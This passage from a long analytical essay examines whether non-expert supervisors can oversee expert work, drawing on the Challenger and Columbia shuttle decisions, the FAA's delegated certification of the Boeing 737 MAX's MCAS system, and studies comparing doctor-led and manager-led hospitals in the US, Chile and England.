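NASA headquarters did get a briefing on the seals that August. Feynman noticed that one line of the briefing's recommendations called the lack of a good second seal "most critical" while another said it was safe to continue flying. A lay reader could have seen that these lines needed explaining but would have had trouble judging the explanation, which was based on a computer model of burning rubber.

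In December Thiokol asked for the O-ring problem to be closed in Marshall's tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's records listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called this entry an error, but because of it the final reviews had no open O-ring problem to discuss. A non-expert could have checked whether the file was complete, but the result would have been falsely reassuring.

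The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of change the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarises her account as people gradually redefining as normal what they first regarded as an anomaly. Mulloy told the commission that nobody had originally anticipated any erosion. When erosion appeared, managers set a limit for it, and he agreed that they had accepted more of it as experience grew. At one stage the worst predicted erosion was 0.090 inches, and tests had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring would seal with 0.125 inches missing. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, found afterwards that the booster project no longer counted erosion as an anomaly, so the system for reporting anomalies did not pick it up.

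In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report on Challenger, Feynman objected to how NASA officials reasoned about O-ring erosion. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called that a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge's design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. A safe landing is also a poor outcome check on the safety margin, because it shows that some margin was left but not how much.

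### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. On the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, the rings had been at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly inspected the boosters after that flight and found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Cold makes the rubber harder, and he compared sealing the joint with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

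At 8:45 that evening the engineers presented their case by telephone to Marshall's staff in Huntsville and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

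Hardy, by then deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. He later acknowledged that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but said he had been quoted out of context. The engineers' evidence had gaps, and NASA officials said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

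Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

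The next morning a booster joint leaked. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Lund realised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

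### What a plot of every flight shows

The discussion of temperature that night focused on the flights with damaged O-rings. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published two plots of damage against temperature, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. The first shows only the seven flights with damage. Its points form a rough U, with damage at both ends of the temperature range, so temperature appears to make little difference. The second adds the flights without damage, which are all at the warm end.

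The Presidential Commission gave the counts:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be damaged is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence a little because it uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the data. A lay reader could see the pattern in the table without the calculation, just by asking what happened on the other flights. Neither Marshall's managers nor Thiokol's engineers included those flights in the comparison.

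The full plot would still not have settled the matter the way Marshall wanted. The forecast for launch was 31°F, far below the temperature of any previous flight, so any estimate had to extrapolate. Dalal and his colleagues put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. At 13%, the best available analysis would have implied that Challenger would probably survive. Engineers could not have used that number to prove that the seals would fail, nor could managers have used it to prove that they were safe, so the decision depended on which side had to provide the proof.

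### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that management's figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Someone with no knowledge of rockets could do this calculation, and could also compare the figure with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100.

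The shuttle's successes were weak evidence for the managers' figure. Even if the true risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss would have been 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so a clean record was likely under either estimate.

Engineers disagreed among themselves, as well as with managers, about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer consulting for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. Marshall's estimate was much closer to the independent engineer's than Rocketdyne's was, which is some evidence that the centre had kept its in-house competence. But NASA's management, to whom Marshall's engineers reported, still claimed 1 in 100,000. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability,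 Will Willoughby, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything". Von Braun had also distrusted statistics, but he had insisted on testing everything on the ground first.

### The warning on its way up

The senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the teleconference. Thiokol's engineers in Utah had said not to launch, but after the managers' meeting Thiokol told Marshall that the data were inconclusive and that it recommended launching. At 5 a.m. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather and that everyone now agreed. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, heard anything about the O-rings, although Mulloy had telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea.

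Mulloy explained that his level had resolved the question and nobody had broken a launch rule. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Presidential Commission, replied that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference.

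Lucas said that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, though this is easy to say after an accident. Aldrich and Moore could have used that information without understanding rubber seals. When a manufacturer's own engineers don't want their product to fly, a supervisor has a good reason to stop and ask questions. Each summary passed to higher management left out more of the disagreement, which was the part a non-expert could have used most easily.

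### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA let some outsiders study the shuttle's risks. One of them, the risk researcher Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, analysed the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat during its return. She recalls in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that she chose the tiles because astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office were worried about them in 1988. In 2003, damage to the heat shield destroyed the shuttle Columbia.

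The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January and hit the front edge of the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles before and they had landed safely, so managers had come to regard foam strikes mostly as a maintenance problem. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

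While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get the Defense Department to photograph the wing, but managers did not support the requests. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who required the pictures and found no formal requirement. The engineers had to show that the damage might be serious before they could get the pictures they needed to show that it was. The board recognised that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, a reversal of the usual burden of proof that had also occurred on the night before Challenger's launch.

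Without pictures, the engineers used a model called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam might have cut into the tiles. Its developers had based it on tests with pieces of foam no larger than 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit Columbia was more than 1,000 cubic inches. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the model usually overestimated damage. Crater was also a model of tiles, and the front edge of the wing was made of carbon panels. A manager without the expertise to check the engineers' judgment could still have asked how big the test pieces had been.

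The briefing slides made people less likely to ask that question. One slide's title said the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the estimates erred on the safe side. The warning that the foam was far outside the tested range was at the bottom, in the smallest type of bullet point. The board thought a senior manager could easily have read this slide without realising that the crew's lives might be in danger.

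### Ignorance or incentives?

Diane Vaughan wrote most of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents. She attributes both to a culture of pressure to keep flying, deference to hierarchy and attachment to rules. In her account, people can endanger a crew without realizing it, because each decision looks reasonable compared with the one before it.

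*The Challenger Accident* is also sympathetic to Marshall's managers. It argues that the commission judged them with hindsight and gave too little weight to evidence that the joint was safe, and that the managers had studied the joint and sincerely believed in its safety. The argument relies partly on what the managers said after the accident, when they had reputations to protect. But the ground firings had succeeded, and the managers plausibly believed what they told their superiors. That doesn't show that their belief was reasonable, given what Ray and Miller had written.

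Simple ignorance of engineering is a poor explanation. Lucas had been a materials specialist in Marshall's laboratories. Ray and Miller had addressed their 1979 memo, which called the joint unacceptable, to Hardy and one other person. Lund ran Thiokol's engineering department and had presented the case against launching himself. He reversed his advice within about half an hour. The main new point Mason remembered from that half hour was an old test in which damaged rings had still sealed. Otherwise Lund had the same data as before, but he was now judging it as a manager rather than as an engineer.

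The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's comments had much influence on him. Either way, Marshall was asking for candid advice from a company that depended on it for business, after making clear which answer it disliked. Hardy may have thought that refusing to launch against Thiokol's advice was a safeguard, but it also gave Thiokol a reason to withdraw its objection.

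Ignorance still mattered, because nobody knew how the O-rings would behave at 31°F. James Kingsbury, who ran science and engineering at Marshall, later said that NASA had not fully understood the design. More expertise might have reduced that uncertainty, but someone still had to decide what to do before it was resolved. Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to hear the engineers and then overrule them. He objected to having to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally required proof that it was safe. A supervisor who knew nothing about O-rings could have insisted on the usual proof of safety.

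## The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA office that oversaw all of Boeing's airliners had 45 people, while Marshall assigned 140 to a single rocket contract. Boeing's own employees therefore did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

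Both crashes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA knew MCAS existed, but its technical staff had never seen a full description of the version that flew.

### Checkers on the manufacturer's payroll

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, this work goes to a unit inside the manufacturer. Boeing's unit has about 1,500 people. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, explains that they legally represent the FAA although Boeing employs and pays them. They decide whether data from Boeing's ordinary engineering groups meets the rules. The FAA makes some decisions itself and audits the rest. The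 unit's members are specialists, but they aren't independent, because they work for the company they are checking.

The staffing figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned the review after the second crash, and it had an independent chairman and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Of the 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office, 24 were engineers, and only 6 were senior. The 24 engineers had to decide the retained items and supervise the ODA unit, which had more than 60 people for each FAA engineer. Each of Boeing's five airliner programmes got two technical staff, some new to the job. Even an engineer can still be a non-specialist when supervising a flight-control system he or she has never worked on.

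At first the FAA let the ODA unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that it met the rules. The FAA later delegated more of these plans to the unit, along with safety documents on MCAS that it had originally kept for itself.

### From fast turns to low speeds

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed its aerodynamics. Without MCAS, the plane might have failed the FAA's handling requirements in tight turns at high speed.

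Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail that they move with the control column. The horizontal stabilizer, a larger surface in front of the elevators, normally keeps the aircraft balanced so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling. MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how heavy the column felt. The FAA had not written its rules with this use in mind, and it was risky because a stabilizer that moves far enough can overpower the elevators.

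During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, in which the wings lose lift, so it extended MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. The review's chairman said MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

Boeing's safety analysis did not keep up:

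| Version of the software requirements | What changed | Documented safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | MCAS worked at high speeds only | Yes |
| Revision D (early 2016) | Boeing added low speeds | None found |
| Revision E | Version that the FAA certified | None found |

Boeing had decided that high-speed flight was the critical case, so it saw no need for a new analysis when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Only a specialist could judge whether that was right, but anyone could have noticed that the safety assessment covered Revision C while the aircraft used Revision E.

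### Why one sensor was enough to activate it

MCAS used readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the aircraft stalls. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that in both crashes a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall and MCAS responded by pushing the nose down.

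The aircraft measured the angle of attack on both sides, but Boeing had built MCAS into an existing single-channel system that did not compare sensors. The FAA's rules for new versions of old aircraft made this easy to overlook. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to assess the parts it changes and the parts that those changes affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not cover how they could affect MCAS.

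Boeing had analyzed sensor failures only in what it considered the worst case, where one sensor was lost and the other gave wrong readings. It had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS made it dangerous for just one sensor to be wrong, which is far more likely than both failing. For example, if each sensor independently failed on 1 flight in 100,000, both would fail on only 1 flight in 10 billion.

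Boeing also made the required reliability easier to reach. Its hazard assessment rated one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so the chance of it had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the system's chance of failing by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, which allowed the system itself to fail as often as 1 time in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA guidance behind the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights.

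### Four seconds to react

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS. It assumed they would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought the pilots could overcome. If a pilot took eight seconds, it would have moved more than 2 degrees.

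The four-second figure came from the FAA's instructions to test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. The three-second part dates to at least 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting either number. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even when the pilots expected something to go wrong. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

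Boeing also assumed that pilots would rebalance the aircraft after each false activation, so several activations would be no worse than one. It gave too little weight to the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off, which could distract the crew from the moving stabilizer. It also expected MAX pilots to have experience on the previous 737, but the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

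### Information that Boeing did not pass on

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not add the change to its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but the important assumptions about pilots appeared only in Boeing's internal documents. The summary also arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

Around early 2016, while Boeing was extending MCAS, the description of the software disappeared from the draft pilot manual. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need therefore knew too little about MCAS to realise that anything was missing.

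Investigators disagree about how much of this was deliberate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the House report's finding that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General audited the certification in 2021 and concluded more mildly that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that doing so had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

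Some of Boeing's omissions may have been honest mistakes. Its engineers did not think of MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker version of the Boeing 767 already had it. But the tanker's version, like Revision C, covered only high speeds.

### Information that nobody put together

Other information did reach the FAA, but in pieces. Boeing submitted many documents as revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several documents. Boeing also discussed MCAS with separate groups at the FAA. The pilots who evaluate how an aircraft will work in everyday service did not learn enough from the certification staff to understand what MCAS could do.

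The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on the new use of the stabilizer, and that this paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. The review's members made this judgment after the crashes, so they may overestimate how obvious the danger would have been. But the FAA needed those details to have a chance of seeing the danger, and the Department of Transportation OIG found that the agency did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

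More paperwork wouldn't have helped, since the certification had already produced many long documents. The review recommends that the FAA refuse any description of a function that is split among several documents, a rule that takes very little expertise to enforce.

### Pressure on the delegated checkers

Members of Boeing's ODA unit who had trouble with a technical question had to try to resolve it inside the unit first. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on these employees, and the FAA had already made a formal finding about it after interviewing them. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure its staff were adequately independent.

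It is less clear that this pressure affected MCAS. At Thiokol, managers overruled engineers who objected to the launch, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review doesn't describe any ODA checker who recognised the danger of MCAS and kept quiet. Pressure may have contributed less to these crashes than missing information did, although it would also have discouraged people from looking for problems.

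### When the supervised company chooses what to show

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found it unclear how people decided what to present to the FAA's Boeing office. One FAA rule requires that trained pilots can safely use the equipment in the cockpit. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to this rule, and nobody assessed whether MCAS met it.

Technical competence inside the agency, which NASA valued so highly, is worth much less when the supervised company decides what the agency looks at. The share of faulty work that a supervisor rejects depends on how much of it the supervisor sees and how often the supervisor recognises the faults. Suppose that a regulator sees 20% of the faulty systems and recognises 90% of those as faulty, so that it catches 18% of the total. Hiring engineers who never miss a fault would raise that to 20%, while showing its present engineers half of the faulty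 systems would raise it to 45%.

The selection is also likely to leave out the most important faults, even if everyone is honest. Boeing's engineers thought MCAS was familiar and considered high speeds the critical case. These beliefs help explain both why the design was unsafe and why Boeing did not highlight it to the FAA. The same kind of correlated error can arise when AI developers assess their own systems.

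Other aviation authorities publish guidelines on what manufacturers must show them, typically based on how critical or novel an item is, or on past experience. These guidelines help only if someone other than the manufacturer applies them, since Boeing's engineers would have said that MCAS wasn't novel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that manufacturers list every proposed change, "no matter how trivial", and describe what it connects to. The FAA could then decide for itself which changes to examine, or pick some at random. But sorting through the list would take time, and the FAA's Boeing office was already short of engineers.

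### The case for delegation

Commercial aviation has a good safety record under delegation. In the five years before the review, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had one passenger death in more than ten years. Most aviation authorities delegate, and according to the review, even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The safety record is only weak evidence for delegation, though, because it also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control.

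A stronger argument for delegation is that the FAA has too few engineers to repeat all of Boeing's work. View from the Wing puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, compared with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. It gives no source for these figures, but the argument holds even if they are somewhat wrong. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review thinks that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, which is a reason for the FAA to keep control of the most dangerous systems and delegate only the rest. To do this, the FAA has to know which systems are the most dangerous.

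Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replies that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months show that the rules were inadequate.

### Delegation since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say in who joins an ODA unit. Two months later, Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, was still urging the FAA to implement the law without delay (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021).

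The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations in 2021, two of which were still open in June 2026. One is for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs. The other is for it to set clear procedures for the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will use an aircraft. Both concern weaknesses that contributed to MCAS being overlooked.

The FAA also had trouble measuring pilots' reactions independently. According to a staff report for the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of recertifying the MAX, and they checked an assumption about pilots' reactions that had proved wrong in the two crashes.

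The FAA took back some of the authority it had delegated to Boeing, but never all of it. In November 2019 it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. When the MAX returned to service in 2020, the FAA (2020) said it would inspect each new aircraft in person. In 2022 it also took back the authority to issue these certificates for the Boeing 787 because of production faults.

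According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return this authority in August 2023, and the Inspector General later found they had no objective criteria for doing so. For the 787, they had relied on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX, and the FAA capped production. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the blowout.

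The next attempt was more careful. The FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some certificates from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, because inspections by both sides had produced comparable findings over eight months. This comparison is much better evidence than three inspections, although the announcement gives no figures and two groups of inspectors can agree because they miss the same faults. It also does not show how well delegation works for approving designs. An aircraft with the original MCAS could have passed this inspection, because the fault was in the design that the FAA had approved.

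## Doctors and managers at the head of hospitals

Hospitals allow a better comparison of expert and non-expert supervisors than the Manhattan Project, the space shuttle or the 737 MAX. Each of those had one set of supervisors, so it is hard to say how a different kind would have done. Many hospitals do similar work, but some are run by a doctor and others by a career manager, and they record how many of their patients die.

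### Should experts lead experts?

Amanda Goodall has argued, alone and with co-authors, that experts need other experts to lead them. On this view, a doctor should run a hospital and a leading scholar a research university. One reason is that a leader who has done the work can tell good work from bad. Such a leader should also hire better people, since Paul Graham's design paradox doesn't apply to someone who has taste. Staff may also take a boss more seriously if he or she used to do their job.

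Mumford and colleagues made a related point in a 2002 review of research on leading creative people. They argued that leaders need technical expertise and creative problem-solving skills to give structure to creative work, which often starts from an ill-defined task. These skills also give leaders the credibility to influence people. Much of the review's evidence is correlations between leaders' technical skill and their organisations' performance, which could also arise because successful organisations attract more skilled leaders.

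Research on public services has the same difficulty. Netra, Pihl-Thingvad and Winter (2025) note in *The association between public managers' type of education and prioritizing core service* that past studies link specialist managers, whose professional background matches the work they oversee, to better performance in that field.

### America's top-ranked hospitals

In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) presented what she called the first evidence on whether hospitals do better when doctors run them. She took the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties from the 2009 US News & World Report rankings and checked whether each chief executive had trained in medicine. Some hospitals were on more than one list.

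The magazine scored hospitals out of 100. Resources such as nurses and equipment made up 30% of the score. Another 35% depended mostly on how many patients died within 30 days of admission, after adjusting for how ill they were. The remaining 35% came mostly from a survey that asked specialist doctors to name the best hospitals in their field.

| Specialty | Hospitals led by doctors | Average score under managers | Average score under doctors |
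|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 51 of 100 | 23.6 | 31.6 |
| Digestive disorders | 34 of 100 | 18.9 | 28.0 |
| Heart and heart surgery | 37 of 100 | 22.4 | 31.5 |

The gap of 8 to 9 points is large compared with the spread of scores and is unlikely to be due to chance. But in cancer, the scores of doctor-led hospitals varied about four times as much as those of manager-led ones. No hospital on the cancer list scored below 19.3, so most of the extra variation must come from some doctor-led hospitals with very high scores. These hospitals raise the average, although Goodall still found the association when she used ranks instead of scores.

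Goodall says her results don't prove that doctors make better leaders. She looked at hospitals at one point in time, so she could not see whether a hospital improved after a doctor took over. The best hospitals may prefer to appoint doctors, or doctors may prefer to work for them. Doctors led fewer than 4% of all American hospitals at the time, so the elite hospitals chose their leaders differently from the rest. A famous research hospital might have a tradition of appointing doctors and also do well in a survey of doctors, whatever its chief executive is like.

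She argues that the pattern is still interesting because top hospitals have the widest choice of candidates and disproportionately choose doctors. This is good evidence only if hospital boards can tell who will make a good chief executive.

### Chile changes how it chooses chief executives

A stronger test follows hospitals as they switch from one kind of leader to another. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, did this in Chile, where doctors ran 99% of public hospitals in 2004. After a scandal over illegal payments to senior officials, Congress passed a law in 2003 that opened top public jobs to competition. Before that, a superior could usually appoint anyone they liked. Under the new system, a recruitment firm grades the applicants, a committee shortlists three, and the superior chooses one of them. The reform also raised hospital chief executives' pay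 by about 25%.

Of the 182 hospitals in the study, 88 adopted the system between 2005 and 2019. Muñoz and Otero compared the change in each adopter's death rate with the change at hospitals that had not yet adopted it. The adopters were larger and had slightly higher death rates at the start, but before the reform their death rates followed the same trend as the others', so any later divergence was probably due to the reform. In the three years after adoption, deaths in hospital fell by about 8%, or about two deaths per 1,000 patients, relative to the comparison hospitals.

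Healthier patients probably don't explain the fall in deaths under the new chief executives. Patients in Chile's public system cannot choose their hospital, and hospitals cannot legally turn them away for being too ill. Muñoz and Otero used patients' ages, diagnoses and insurance to predict how many would die, and the prediction did not fall after the reform. They also found no increase in deaths at home or in nearby hospitals, where rejected patients might have ended up.

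By 2019, doctors ran only 53% of the hospitals that had adopted the system. The reform raised the share of chief executives with management training by 36 percentage points, from 28%. Some of the new appointees were doctors who had also studied management, and others had degrees in subjects such as business, accounting or engineering. They mostly replaced doctors without management training. Deaths fell by different amounts depending on whom the hospital appointed:

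| Chief executive after the reform | Change in death rate |
|---|---|
| Doctor with management training | about −9% |
| Non-doctor with management training | about −8% |
| No management training | about −3%, not clearly different from zero |

Hospitals that had mostly been run by doctors did better under trained managers, including those who had never studied medicine. This is a problem for the strong version of Goodall's thesis, but the estimates for the two trained groups are too imprecise to show that a medical background is useless. The p-value that Muñoz and Otero report implies that the true gap could be roughly 9 percentage points in favour of doctors or 7 in favour of non-doctors.

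The training itself may not have caused the improvement either. Muñoz and Otero acknowledge that people who are already good managers may be more likely to study management. They also cite evidence that business-trained chief executives did not improve the performance of private firms, but that training middle managers and supervisors in American wartime factories did improve results.

The higher pay may have attracted better candidates, but it doesn't seem to have made people work harder. In 13 hospitals the existing chief executive stayed on through the new process, and deaths there did not fall significantly.

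Before the reform, many doctors believed that only doctors could run a hospital. One doctor who ran a hospital told a government survey that an engineer belonged in an advisory role, because a doctor could tell a non-medical boss, "You don't understand this, you can't comment". Goodall's argument that expert leaders have more credibility implies the same problem for non-medical bosses. But fewer doctors left after the reform, when more might have left if credibility were the main consideration. Muñoz and Otero suspect that the new chief executives offered doctors better conditions, such as flexible schedules, although they base this on conversations and did not measure it.

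### English chief executives who changed hospitals

Margaret Thatcher asked the deputy chairman of the Sainsbury's supermarket chain to study the management of the National Health Service. After his report in 1983, English hospitals gradually replaced management by consensus with general managers who had overall responsibility. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) studied 469 people who ran English public hospitals between 2000 and 2014. Only 7% were doctors, and 26% had a postgraduate management qualification.

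To test whether it mattered who the chief executive was, the researchers predicted each hospital's results from its size, its patients, the year and its own usual performance. They then measured how far the actual results under each chief executive differed from the prediction. If good chief executives make a difference, someone who beats the prediction at one hospital should tend to beat it at the next. The researchers could check this for 95 people who had spent at least two years at each of two hospitals.

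They found little consistent evidence of such a pattern in staffing, waiting times, staff satisfaction, finances or clinical results, which included deaths after heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures. A chief executive who did unusually well at one hospital typically did not do so at the next, which suggests that the success had more to do with the hospital and the period than with the chief executive.

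Hospital boards seem to have thought otherwise. Some chief executives consistently earned more than others as they moved between hospitals. Those at the 75th percentile of these differences earned more than those at the 25th by 12% of average pay. Doctors earned between £5,500 and £13,800 a year more than chief executives without a clinical background, depending on how the researchers adjusted for noise in the data. If boards pay for differences that do not show up in results, the appointments made by America's top hospitals are weak evidence that doctors are better at the job.

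A revised version of the paper, *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, says its findings are not explained by boards giving the best people the hardest hospitals, where good results were less likely. Short tenures may partly explain them, since the average chief executive stayed in a job for less than four years. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers write that those who stayed longer seemed to have more success in changing things. Change also took time in Chile, where deaths fell gradually over the three years after the reform.

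The same summary contains the best evidence from either country in favor of expert leaders. Medically trained chief executives achieved higher clinical quality when they ran teaching hospitals, but this advantage disappeared when they moved to another type of hospital. Perhaps medical knowledge helps a leader most where the medicine is most advanced. But only 5 of the 95 people in the main analysis were doctors and another 20 were nurses or other health professionals, so the finding is probably based on very few people's careers.

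The Chilean and English results partly conflict. Muñoz and Otero point out that the English reforms gave chief executives more freedom and stronger incentives but did little to change who got the job. About a quarter of English chief executives had postgraduate management training, close to the Chilean figure before the reform.

Muñoz and Otero also tried to measure how good individual chief executives were, and found that this mattered a great deal. But only 78 of the 673 people in that analysis had moved between hospitals. When someone has run only one hospital, it is difficult to tell whether it did well because of the manager or just had a few good years, which is why the English researchers included only people who had run at least two. The 8% fall in deaths is more reliable because it doesn't depend on these individual ratings. It comes from comparing hospitals that had adopted the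 reform with those that had not.

### Running a hospital and judging a treatment

The chief executive of a Chilean public hospital manages staff, money, buildings and equipment, and coordinates with the rest of the health system. This work falls mostly under one of a supervisor's four jobs, choosing people and approaches. Other doctors can check the medical work. English hospital boards had to include a medical director and a nursing director, so a chief executive with no clinical background always had clinicians to ask.

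All three hospital studies therefore measure how well an organisation does under a particular kind of leader. None of them tests whether the leader could tell if a surgeon was right to operate, and hospital-wide results can hide such mistakes. If a surgeon performs an unnecessary operation and the patient survives, the hospital's death rate goes down because it has treated one more patient with no more deaths. Adjusting for diagnoses helps only if the diagnoses are right, and in Chile the doctor in charge of the patient records the diagnosis.

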